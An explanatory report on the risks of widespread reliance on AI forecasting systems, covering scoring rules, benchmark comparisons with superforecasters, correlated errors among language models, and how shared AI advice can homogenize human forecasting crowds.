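# Risks of Widespread Reliance on AI Forecasters

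## What AI forecasters are and how people rely on them

An AI forecaster is a system that uses one or more large language models to estimate the probability of future events, usually after searching recent news. A user asks, for instance, whether a company will go public before March, and gets back a number such as 7%, often with a page of reasons. Startups including FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen offer such forecasts, and anyone with access to ChatGPT or Claude can ask for one.

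The questions and scoring rules used for AI forecasters come from research on human judgment. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts, and found that the experts did barely better than chance (Tim Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). Tetlock later described a small group of people with real skill, whom he called superforecasters. They are now the usual human standard for judging AI forecasters.

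In 2026 the best AI forecasters roughly matched that standard on ordinary forecasting questions, so people and institutions have good reason to use them. Wide use also brings risks that cannot be seen from a single accurate forecast. Many users can make the same error, and human forecasters can start to think alike or lose their skill. Outsiders can plant false news for the systems to find, a published forecast can change the event it predicts, and people can trust the systems more than the evidence justifies.

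### Probability forecasts and how to score them

A forecast can be checked only if people can later agree on the answer to the question. Question writers therefore add resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as a yes, which source will be used to decide, and by what date. A typical question on the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a stock-market listing with the US securities regulator before 15 March 2026. "Will OpenAI go public soon?" would have been too vague to check, because people could disagree about what counts as "soon".

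In a survey of the field, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the task as

π̂ = P̂(Z = 1 | I_t), with t < τ.

Z is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. I_t is the information available before the moment t when the forecaster answers, τ is the date the question resolves, and π̂ is the forecaster's reported probability. The limit on I_t matters in testing because a system that finds an article from after t, or whose training text already contained the outcome, is looking up the answer, so its score doesn't measure forecasting ability. Live tournaments mostly avoid this problem because nobody yet knows the outcome.

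A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. A single outcome is almost no evidence of calibration, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. It is also easy to be calibrated without being informative. Suppose 30 out of 100 questions resolve yes. A forecaster that gives every question 30% is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Another forecaster gives 10% to fifty of the questions, 5 of which resolve yes, and 50% to the other fifty, 25 of which resolve yes. It is just as well calibrated, and its forecasts are more useful because they separate the more likely events from the less likely ones.

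The Brier score captures both qualities. For a yes-or-no question, it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. In the example above, the forecaster who always answers 30% scores 0.21, and the more discriminating one scores 0.17.

Here is the calculation for three invented questions.

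| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates at its next meeting? | 0.90 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| Will dockworkers strike before June? | 0.30 | No (0) | 0.09 |
| Will parliament pass the budget by the deadline? | 0.60 | No (0) | 0.36 |

The average is 0.46 / 3, or about 0.153. Someone who answered 50% three times would have scored 0.25. The score penalizes confident misses heavily. A forecast of 95% on the budget instead of 60% would have raised the average to 0.334, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

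Forecasters like this rule because it rewards honesty. Suppose the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster reports f. The expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The first term is zero only when f equals p, so reporting p gives the lowest expected score. Averaging the plain distance between forecast and outcome doesn't reward honesty in this way. If p is 0.7, the expected distance is 0.7 − 0.4f, which is smallest when the forecaster claims certainty by reporting 1.

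Brier scores are hard to interpret, so ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, now leads with a converted score called the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines it as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Perfect foresight scores 100, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The three-question forecaster above would score about 61, which does not mean that 61% of the answers were right. The post originally stated that the index had the same honesty property as the Brier score. Taking the square root breaks that property, and the Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error after a reader objected. Both scores still rank forecasters in the same order.

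### From question to number

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, a question about a new philanthropic project against respiratory infections. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (helper processes researching separately) and opened 16 websites. After five minutes, and at a cost of $8, it returned a 7% probability, with 212 sources and an explanation based largely on the number of cold viruses and the difficulty of getting people to use a preventive spray for a mild illness.

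Most AI forecasters follow a similar sequence. The system starts from the question's text, including background, resolution criteria and fine print. A language model then breaks the question into sub-questions and generates search queries. The pipeline of Cassi AI, the company at the top of ForecastBench in July 2026, then filters out stale or irrelevant results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

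During retrieval, the system searches for documents and places them, or a summary of them, in the model's context, the text on which the model bases its answer. Nearly all the information the system can use about the past few weeks enters at this step, which also makes it a natural target for attack. Some systems search once, while others search repeatedly, basing new queries on earlier results. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, an account of the platform's AI tournaments, reports that repeated searching tends to do better. It also reports that winning bots used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the rest.

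Metaculus publishes the short prompt that its own bots use to make forecasts. It casts the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview and supplies the question and a news summary. Before giving a probability, the model must state how much time remains, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

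Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different probabilities on different runs. Designers therefore collect several forecasts, from one model or from several, and combine them. If five runs give 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 24%, the median is 7% but the mean is 10%, because the mean is more sensitive to the one high forecast. Cassi's system instead uses another language model to analyse the reasoning behind the separate forecasts and produce the final one. Most tournament winners also adjust the combined forecast to correct for past miscalibration, and cap extreme values to limit how much a single miss can hurt their score.

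Metaculus estimates that this scaffolding around the model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, but it cannot make a weak model forecast well.

### Accuracy in late 2026

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, is the newest large comparison. It set a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots in Metaculus' summer tournament, and the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question. Metaculus' scores use logarithms of probabilities instead of squares. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 0.26 points means the professionals gave what happened about a quarter of one per cent more probability, in relative terms. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 94 times in 100.

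The gap between the bot team and professional forecasters has narrowed abruptly. In four tournaments between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.03 points, with no sign of catching up. In spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions both teams answered that spring, but lost by larger margins than they won by. The result was a statistical tie, but with only about a hundred questions, the true difference could still be a few points in either direction.

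Harford found that in autumn 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on ForecastBench's Brier Index, and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8. Both are equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little above 61. A score of 68.9 is much better than guessing but far from perfect. A forecaster would get this score by giving 68.9% to every event that then happens and 31.1% to every event that does not.

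The Forecasting Research Institute had already announced probable parity in July, with systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its staff had earlier projected parity for May 2027, with a range from April 2026 to May 2028. The index values in those announcements are not comparable. Superforecasters scored 70.6 in the earlier post and 68.9 in the autumn, although they had made no new forecasts. According to *The copier line*, a critical analysis of the benchmark, the published index can fall just because the figure used to rescale it has changed. Only the gap between two forecasters on the same day is informative, and even that depends on human forecasts from 2024 and an adjustment for question difficulty.

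Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to humans and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in late August. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

These figures describe the best systems. In the summer tournament, an aggregate of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published in November, estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasters, which would bring them level with top humans around the end of the year. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a sports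 database or a climate record can settle some of ForecastBench's questions, unlike the problems decision-makers bring. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but whether a good record transfers to unfamiliar questions is a serious issue for any user.

### Four kinds of reliance

People can rely on an AI forecast in ways that leave very different amounts of room for catching a mistake.

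The mildest way to rely on an AI forecast is to treat it as advice, weighing the number and the reasons alongside other evidence before making up one's own mind. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report by a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, uses AI forecasts this way. The 568 experts in its July survey rated US democracy at 60 on a scale of 0 to 100. For the end of the year, human forecasters on Metaculus expected a rating of 51, while the AI forecasters Mantic and FutureSearch each gave 56. The report prints these figures together, so readers can see the disagreement. A companion page, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), adds the reasons and the dates, which show that Mantic's forecasts were almost six weeks old when the expert survey closed.

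People can also consult an AI forecaster, remain unpersuaded, and decide for themselves. Alexander asked FutureSearch and Preseen for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. Alexander's political allies had put much of their money and effort into such a treaty, and Alexander kept hoping for one, reasoning that the question lay outside what the systems do well.

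Copying removes that step, because a forecaster, analyst or newsroom issues the AI system's number as their own estimate. There appears to be no documented case of an institution doing this, or of human forecasters submitting AI numbers unchanged. This is weak evidence that copying doesn't happen, because a person who copies an AI system's 7% leaves the same record as one who reached 7% alone. De Neufville reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. This is a form of advice, but a busy forecaster could easily go from there to copying. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from its tournament bots to prevent copying in the other direction.

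A forecast can also trigger a decision automatically. A simple trading program might buy a contract whenever the AI forecast exceeds the market price by some margin. If a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents, a 70% forecast implies an expected gain of 10 cents. But if the true chance is 55%, the purchase loses 5 cents on average, and the program will keep making it until someone intervenes. A startup founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Alexander had only the founder's word for this but believed it. He explained the profit mostly by speed and diligence, since software can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person would need hours for each. The founder added that the easy profits had ended, partly because other people were now competing with similar systems.

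The last possibility is replacement, where an organisation stops employing or consulting human forecasters because an AI system does the job. This could save money and time. Alexander's query cost $8 and took five minutes, while a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Clear cases of replacement are hard to find, however. The American policy research organisation RAND closed its forecasting programme, which had drawn 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people, but the programme's archive contains no explanation, so the closure isn't evidence that AI replaced them. It does leave one fewer place where a large human crowd makes forecasts, and ForecastBench had used the programme's questions.

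### One wrong forecast and many similar ones

Some of the risk of relying on AI forecasters is familiar. Suppose an AI forecaster gives an event a 10% chance when 30% would have been right. A company that skips insurance because of that forecast suffers an uninsured loss if the event happens. More accurate forecasts and second opinions both reduce this risk, and the harm is limited to those who relied on the forecast.

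Other risks exist only because many people rely on similar forecasts. Suppose a hundred firms each need to forecast every year whether a certain port will close, and each forecast has a 5% chance of being badly wrong. If the firms use separate forecasters with unrelated errors, about five firms will be wrong in a typical year, and fifteen or more will be wrong less than once in a thousand years. If all hundred use the same forecaster, the average is still five, but every firm is wrong in about one year in twenty and none is wrong in the rest. When every firm is wrong, no competitor is prepared to cover the shortfall. Each firm's expected Brier score is the same in both cases, so testing forecasters one at a time, as most headline comparisons do, can't reveal the difference.

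A forecast can also cause harm without being wrong. A reasonable forecast that a bank is in trouble could cause that trouble if enough depositors read it.

How similar today's AI forecasters are is therefore a separate question from how good they are, and there is reason to suspect that they are similar. Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots in spring 2026, and the top twelve all got their news through the same service, AskNews, although they ran on models from several different companies. The independent bot that won the tournament also got some of its news through AskNews. When Alexander put the question about colds to Preseen as well, the answer was 8.8%, close to FutureSearch's 7%. The two systems could have agreed because they weighed the evidence separately and reached similar answers, or because they found the same articles and made the same mistake.

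## Correlated errors: why several AI forecasts can be worth little more than one

How much Preseen's forecast about colds adds to FutureSearch's depends on whether the two systems tend to make the same mistakes. Forecasters have correlated errors when their mistakes tend to fall on the same questions and in the same direction. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, an overestimate from one will often be offset by an underestimate from the other, and the average will usually beat a typical member of the pair. If both systems run high on the same questions, the average runs high too, and the second forecast adds little.

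### Disagreement and the error of an average

For any group of forecasters and any question,

squared error of the average = average squared error − disagreement.

Write p₁ to p_k for the k forecasts, p̄ for their mean and y for the outcome (1 or 0). Then

(p̄ − y)² = (1/k) Σ(pᵢ − y)² − (1/k) Σ(pᵢ − p̄)².

The squared error of the mean forecast exactly equals the forecasters' average squared error minus their disagreement, measured as the variance of their forecasts. This identity comes from work on neural networks by Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby in the 1990s, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI forecasters. Suppose three forecasters give 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.097. The mean forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, and the gap of 0.007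 is the disagreement. If all three had answered 70%, averaging would have gained nothing.

More disagreement does not by itself make the group more accurate. If the forecasts were instead 40%, 70% and 100%, the disagreement would rise to 0.06, but the average squared error would rise to 0.15, so the group would still score 0.09. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) likewise defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than mere spread among the estimates.

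The disagreement term doesn't contain the outcome, so a user can calculate it before the question resolves. If it is close to zero, averaging the forecasts cannot help much. The user can learn only from outcomes whether the forecasters agree because they are right or because they share a mistake.

### Counting independent forecasters

Correlation, written ρ, is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that rise and fall together exactly. Suppose k forecasters have errors that average zero, with the same variance σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. The average of their errors then has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For n independent forecasters it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

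n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work. As k grows, n approaches a limit of 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
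| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Even a modest correlation between errors greatly reduces how much information a large group adds. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that judged other systems' answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and together the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches the formula. In up to 28% of the comparisons, an analyst who ignored the shared errors would have declared one system significantly better than another when the evidence did not support it.

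The formula leaves out any average tendency to err in one direction. If every forecast is ten points too high, the mean of a thousand forecasts is also ten points too high.

### Three models on 568 questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured ρ for language models making real forecasts. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model saw the question's title and background and had to answer with only a number. None could search for news, and all three are old by the standards of late 2026.

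Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome. GPT-4o and Claude had an error correlation of 0.82, GPT-4o and Gemini 0.75, and Claude and Gemini 0.74, for an average of 0.77. With three models, the effective number of independent forecasts is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Spiro reports about 1.3, which is what the formula gives for an unlimited number of models. By either figure, consulting all three models seems to be barely more informative than consulting one.

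The models also leaned towards "yes". On average, Claude's forecasts were 7 points too high, GPT-4o's 12 and Gemini's 14. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same lean in an earlier generation of models. Twelve models' forecasts averaged well above 50% on 31 questions whose outcomes split almost evenly. Calculating a correlation removes each model's average error, so the 0.77 does not include this lean. It is probably the easiest shared error to correct, though, because anyone with a record of past forecasts can shift later ones down.

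Some of the questions had resolved before the models finished training, so the answers might have been in the training data. Spiro therefore removed 154 questions that all three models had gotten right with extreme confidence. The average correlation on the other 414 was 0.78, so leaked answers don't seem to explain the result. The filter is crude, though, since it also removes easy questions that the models got right without having seen the answers.

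### How much of the correlation is shared luck

A larger problem with the 0.77 is that forecasters' errors can be correlated even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose an event has a true chance of 30% and three forecasters all answer 30%. If the event happens, each has an error of −0.70, and if it doesn't, each has an error of +0.30. Over many such questions, their errors have a correlation of 1 solely because all three are scored against the same chance outcomes.

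Call the true chance π and the forecast f. The measured error is then

f − y = (π − y) + (f − π).

The term π − y is luck, and it is the same for everyone who answers the question. Its variance is π(1 − π), and U is the average of this variance over the questions. The term f − π is the forecaster's own mistake. If each forecaster's mistakes are independent noise with standard deviation s, any two forecasters have an error correlation of U/(U + s²). For example, if every event has a chance of about 11% or 89%, U is about 0.10. With s = 0.17, the correlation is then 0.10/0.129, or about 0.78, so three forecasters with no mistakes in common would have produced Spiro's headline figure.

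The same arithmetic undermines Spiro's comparison with human forecasters. Citing earlier research, Spiro says their errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. On yes-or-no questions with U = 0.08, a correlation of 0.3 would require private noise with a standard deviation of 0.43, almost as much as from choosing between 0% and 100% by coin flip. The human range probably describes some other kind of judgement. A fair comparison would use individual human forecasts on the same 568 questions, but Spiro doesn't give one.

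Spiro's other figures allow a rough estimate of any error the models share once luck is excluded. The aggregate of the human forecasters on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions. Apart from chance variation, no forecaster can score below U, so U is probably no higher than about 0.084. The three models scored 0.161, 0.182 and 0.183, an average of 0.175. Their correlations and average leans then determine how that 0.175 divides up.

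| Part of the models' average Brier score | Size |
|---|---|
| Luck of the outcome | at most 0.084 |
| Mistakes the models share, apart from the lean | at least 0.041 |
| Lean towards "yes" | 0.013 |
| Mistakes particular to one model | 0.037 |

On this estimate, the models' avoidable mistakes have a correlation of about 0.52, not counting the lean, and three models are worth about 1.5 independent ones. If U is really 0.05 because the human aggregate was far from perfect, the correlation rises to 0.67 and the effective number of independent models falls to 1.3. Spiro's conclusion still holds, but in a weaker form.

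By the same calculation, the mean of the three models' forecasts would have scored about 0.150, which is better than the 0.161 scored by Claude, the best of the three, but still far behind the human aggregate. Averaging an unlimited number of models with the same pattern of errors would have lowered the score only to about 0.137.

These estimates rest on strong assumptions, and with 568 questions, the 0.084 is also subject to sampling error. The decomposition assumes that the models had no private access to the outcome, which would be false if answers had leaked. The most important assumption concerns news, which human forecasters on Metaculus could read and the models couldn't. Some of the 0.041 may come from all three models missing the same recent article, a problem that a search engine would have fixed. How much would remain for a 2026 system with retrieval is unknown.

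A higher raw correlation between the errors of newer systems would not prove that they share more mistakes. Measured errors also include luck in how events turn out, which is the same for every forecaster answering the same questions. As forecasters improve, their own mistakes shrink while the luck stays the same size, so the correlation of their measured errors moves towards 1 even if they reason in completely different ways.

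### Wrong answers on questions with known answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models, mostly through two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, where the right answers are fixed in advance. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with a third for random picks among the wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

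More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Hossain and colleagues found the same tendency among the most accurate judges in their tests. On an exam, luck can't explain this agreement, but a faulty answer key could explain part of it. If the key is wrong, all the strong models will give the correct answer and be marked wrong together. Some wrong options are also tempting, and people might choose them just as often, but the leaderboards contain no human answers for comparison.

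This is good evidence that models from different companies are more alike than one might assume from their names. It is only indirect evidence about forecasting, which requires a model to weigh new information and not just recall or work out a fixed answer.

### Which models add something to a team

Aitchison and colleagues, of the forecasting startup Mantic, asked which models a system should combine if it is limited to five forecasts per question. They tested combinations on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus bot tournament held in the second quarter of 2025. The candidates were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions.

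Of the 101 permitted teams, the highest-scoring one combined two forecasts from the specially trained model with one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, excluding Grok lowered the best achievable score by about 1.7 points. Excluding the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6, and excluding only GPT-5 or only Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because those two were close to interchangeable. Grok ranked only third when forecasting alone, but it was hard to replace because its forecasts differed more from the other models'.

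Aitchison and colleagues measured this difference between the forecasts themselves, so shared luck doesn't inflate the similarity. But they chose the best team and scored it on the same 113 questions, which overstates its performance, and they give no confidence intervals. They treat the ranking of the models' contributions as reliable and the sizes as indicative, but with so few questions the ranking could also be partly due to chance. They also let each model supply at most three of a team's five forecasts, so a team of five copies of one model could not have won.

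At least one independent bot maker also included Grok specifically for its low correlation with the other models in the ensemble. That bot came 11th in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, the highest place of any open-source bot.

### When more forecasters make the average worse

In that spring tournament, the best single bot trailed the professional forecasters by 4.51 points. Teams of two to ten bots trailed by only about 2 points, with no reliable difference between team sizes. Beyond ten, scores fell as teams grew, then levelled off at around fifty bots. In Wilson's summer results, adding the rest of the 274 bots to the top ten lowered the score by nearly 12 points.

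Correlated errors alone can't explain why larger teams of bots do worse. If k equally skilled forecasters have errors with variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which never rises as k grows. Correlation can make extra bots useless, but not harmful. Metaculus' explanation is that the bots further down the ranking are less skilled. Its use of the median on yes-or-no questions makes this worse, because the ten best bots in a team of 274 hardly affect the answer.

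Low skill alone doesn't explain the tournament result either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten good bots each have an avoidable error variance of 0.03, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their average has an error variance of 0.0165. Now take 264 weak bots, each with three times the variance. If their errors are independent and average zero, they nearly cancel, and the variance of their mean is 0.0003, far lower than that of the good bots. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.045. A large crowd of weak forecasters therefore does badly when its members make similar errors. The tournament result suggests both low skill and correlated errors, though team scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

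*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result in a test of legal knowledge. A majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a shared wrong answer often won the vote.

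### Where shared errors come from

Spiro suggests, but does not test, three reasons why models from rival companies might make similar errors. The companies train their models on much of the same internet text. They also fine-tune them in similar ways, using human ratings of the answers, which could teach the models to express similar levels of confidence. Finally, the models share a basic architecture. Retrieval is another possible cause in systems that search, because different models may be given the same articles. Metaculus' twelve best in-house bots, for example, all get articles from AskNews.

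A market price can also act as a shared source. In its discussion of copying market prices, Good Judgment cites a correlation of 0.994 for GPT-4.5's forecasts. Systems that each stay close to the same price will agree with one another and repeat any error in the price.

Kim and colleagues' data allow a partial test of the causes internal to the models. On HuggingFace, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and sharing an architecture added about 8 points. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. A common origin therefore matters but can't explain all of the agreement. The regression can't separate the effects of training text from those of fine-tuning, because a company typically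 chooses both.

Aitchison and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, and the resulting model's forecasts were unlike those of most frontier models. Fine-tuning may have caused the difference, but they don't report how the original model would have answered, so the difference may have existed beforehand.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of shared evidence by keeping the model the same and changing what it read. Three copies of gpt-5.4-mini answered 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to 30 documents per question. Each copy read the most relevant half of the documents and a separate share of the rest. The copies then exchanged forecasts and reasons before answering again. This system's Brier score of 0.178 was 12% to 18% better than those of the strongest alternatives. Most of the gain from discussion disappeared when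 every copy read the same documents.

Li and colleagues explain the gain with a formula for how shared evidence creates correlation. If a share r of each copy's error comes from common documents and the rest from private ones, and both sources are equally noisy, the correlation is r²/(r² + (1 − r)²). That is 1 when all the evidence is common, 0.5 when half is, and 0 when none is. The 0 can't be right here, because Li and colleagues, like Spiro, measure errors against the outcome. Even with no common documents, every copy's error would include the same unpredictable part of the outcome, and the copies would still be the same model with the same tendencies. The formula shows how shared evidence can correlate errors, but not how much it does so in practice.

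Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, varied both the models in each group and the information they received. They compared groups that mixed GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with groups of three copies of one model. In some groups every member got the same information, and in others each member got a different piece. This could have separated the effect of the model from that of the evidence, but the information, which a language model had summarised from Metaculus comments, did not significantly improve the forecasts. Splitting it up was therefore a poor test of whether sharing information matters. Xu and colleagues add that the study did not measure whether the mixed groups had more distinct patterns of error, and recommend that future work report both the variety of models and the overlap in their evidence.

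Other kinds of forecasting models also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the COVID-19 forecasts that research groups sent to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In an analysis that sorted up to 58 models into 20 clusters, one cluster still held 14 models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.86. Some of this correlation must again be shared luck, since a sudden wave of infections would throw off every forecast.

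There is experimental evidence that reading the same material causes language models to share errors, and observational evidence that coming from the same company or having the same architecture does too. Shared training text plausibly contributes, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Doing so would require training otherwise identical models on different text, which would be very expensive.

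### What mixing models buys

The easiest way to get several forecasts is to run one model repeatedly. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142, a 6.6% improvement. By the disagreement identity, that gain of 0.010 equals the variance among the runs' forecasts, averaged over the questions. If further runs varied to the same degree, ten would already achieve nine-tenths of the improvement possible from repetition, and a thousand would lower the score only to about 0.141. More runs cannot reduce the remaining error, which comes from chance or from the model and its search.

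Combining different models helps a little more than combining copies of one model. Schneider and Schramm tested this on 202 questions using log loss, a score based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, where lower is better. When every model had the same information, the median of three different models scored 0.501 and the median of three copies scored 0.525. When the information was split among the models, the scores were 0.475 and 0.517. The mixed groups did about 5% and 8% better, but the study did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. Discussion improved the mixed groups' scores by about another 4%, a statistically significant gain when every model had the same information. Groups of copies got slightly worse after discussion, but by no more than chance could explain.

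A good mix of models can even make up for not having the strongest one. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) arranged 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench in 16 overlapping groups. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters, combined using weights learned from separate data, matched or beat the strongest forecaster. Each group had about seventy candidate pairs, and a few would probably come close by luck, so it is less certain that a user could have picked the right pair in advance. Combining more than two models did not reliably improve the result.

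This fits Aitchison and colleagues' results, where which models were combined mattered more than the number of forecasts. Blending GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7. Search may work in a similar way. Metaculus found no single search provider with a consistent advantage, but winning bots drew on more sources than the others. The link between sources and winning is only a correlation, and bot makers who add sources may be more careful in other ways, but it agrees with Li and colleagues' experiment.

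Mixing forecasts is worthwhile, and in these tests it usually improved them by a few per cent. It reduces errors specific to one model or one set of articles, but not errors that all the available models share. Adding a source that differs more from the models would help more, and the obvious candidate is a crowd of people. When Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own, the models became 17% to 28% more accurate. Averaging the human and machine forecasts did better still. That extra gain depends on the people making their forecasts without first consulting the same models.

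## Human forecasting crowds that consult the same AI

A crowd of people can also make correlated errors if everyone consults the same AI forecaster, because each person takes on part of that forecaster's error.

In forecasting, homogenization occurs when people consult the same or similar AI systems and the variance of their forecasts on a question is lower than it would have been without the AI. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for a narrowing of language, perspective and reasoning.

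Lower variance is harmful when people converge on a mistake. But their forecasts can also move closer together because they are better informed, as when half of them learn from the AI about a court ruling they had missed.

### Advice that helps everyone and hurts the crowd

In a simple example, 100 people estimate the probability of an event. Each person's error is their forecast minus the event's true probability. These errors average zero, have a standard deviation of 0.30 (30 percentage points) and are unrelated to anyone else's. The error variance is 0.09 for an individual and 0.09/100 = 0.0009 for the crowd's average forecast.

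Everyone then consults the same AI forecaster, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.10 and is unrelated to theirs. Each person submits a forecast halfway between their own and the AI's. The new error variances are

individual: 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.025

crowd: 0.25 × 0.0009 + 0.25 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0027.

Each person's error variance has fallen by almost three-quarters, but the error variance of the crowd's average has tripled. Averaging the forecasts removes nearly all of the people's separate errors but leaves half of the AI's error, because that part is the same in every forecast.

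If people's errors already had a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because they read the same newspapers, the crowd's error variance would start at 0.09 × (0.2 + 0.8/100), or about 0.019. The same advice would reduce it to 0.25 × 0.0187 + 0.25 × 0.01, or about 0.007. Individuals would improve by the same amount as before, but now the crowd would improve too.

| Before → after advice | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.2 |
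|---|---|---|
| Individual error variance | 0.090 → 0.025 | 0.090 → 0.025 |
| Disagreement among forecasts | 0.089 → 0.022 | 0.071 → 0.018 |
| Crowd's error variance | 0.0009 → 0.0027 | 0.0187 → 0.0072 |
| Effective number of forecasters | 100 → 9.2 | 4.8 → 3.5 |

Advice makes forecasts more alike in both columns, but the crowds differ in how much variety they had to lose. In the independent crowd, advice lowers individual error by 0.065 and disagreement by 0.067, so by the disagreement identity the crowd does slightly worse. In the correlated crowd, disagreement falls by only 0.053. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) describes this as a race between individual accuracy and diversity, in which the crowd improves if diversity falls more slowly than individual error.

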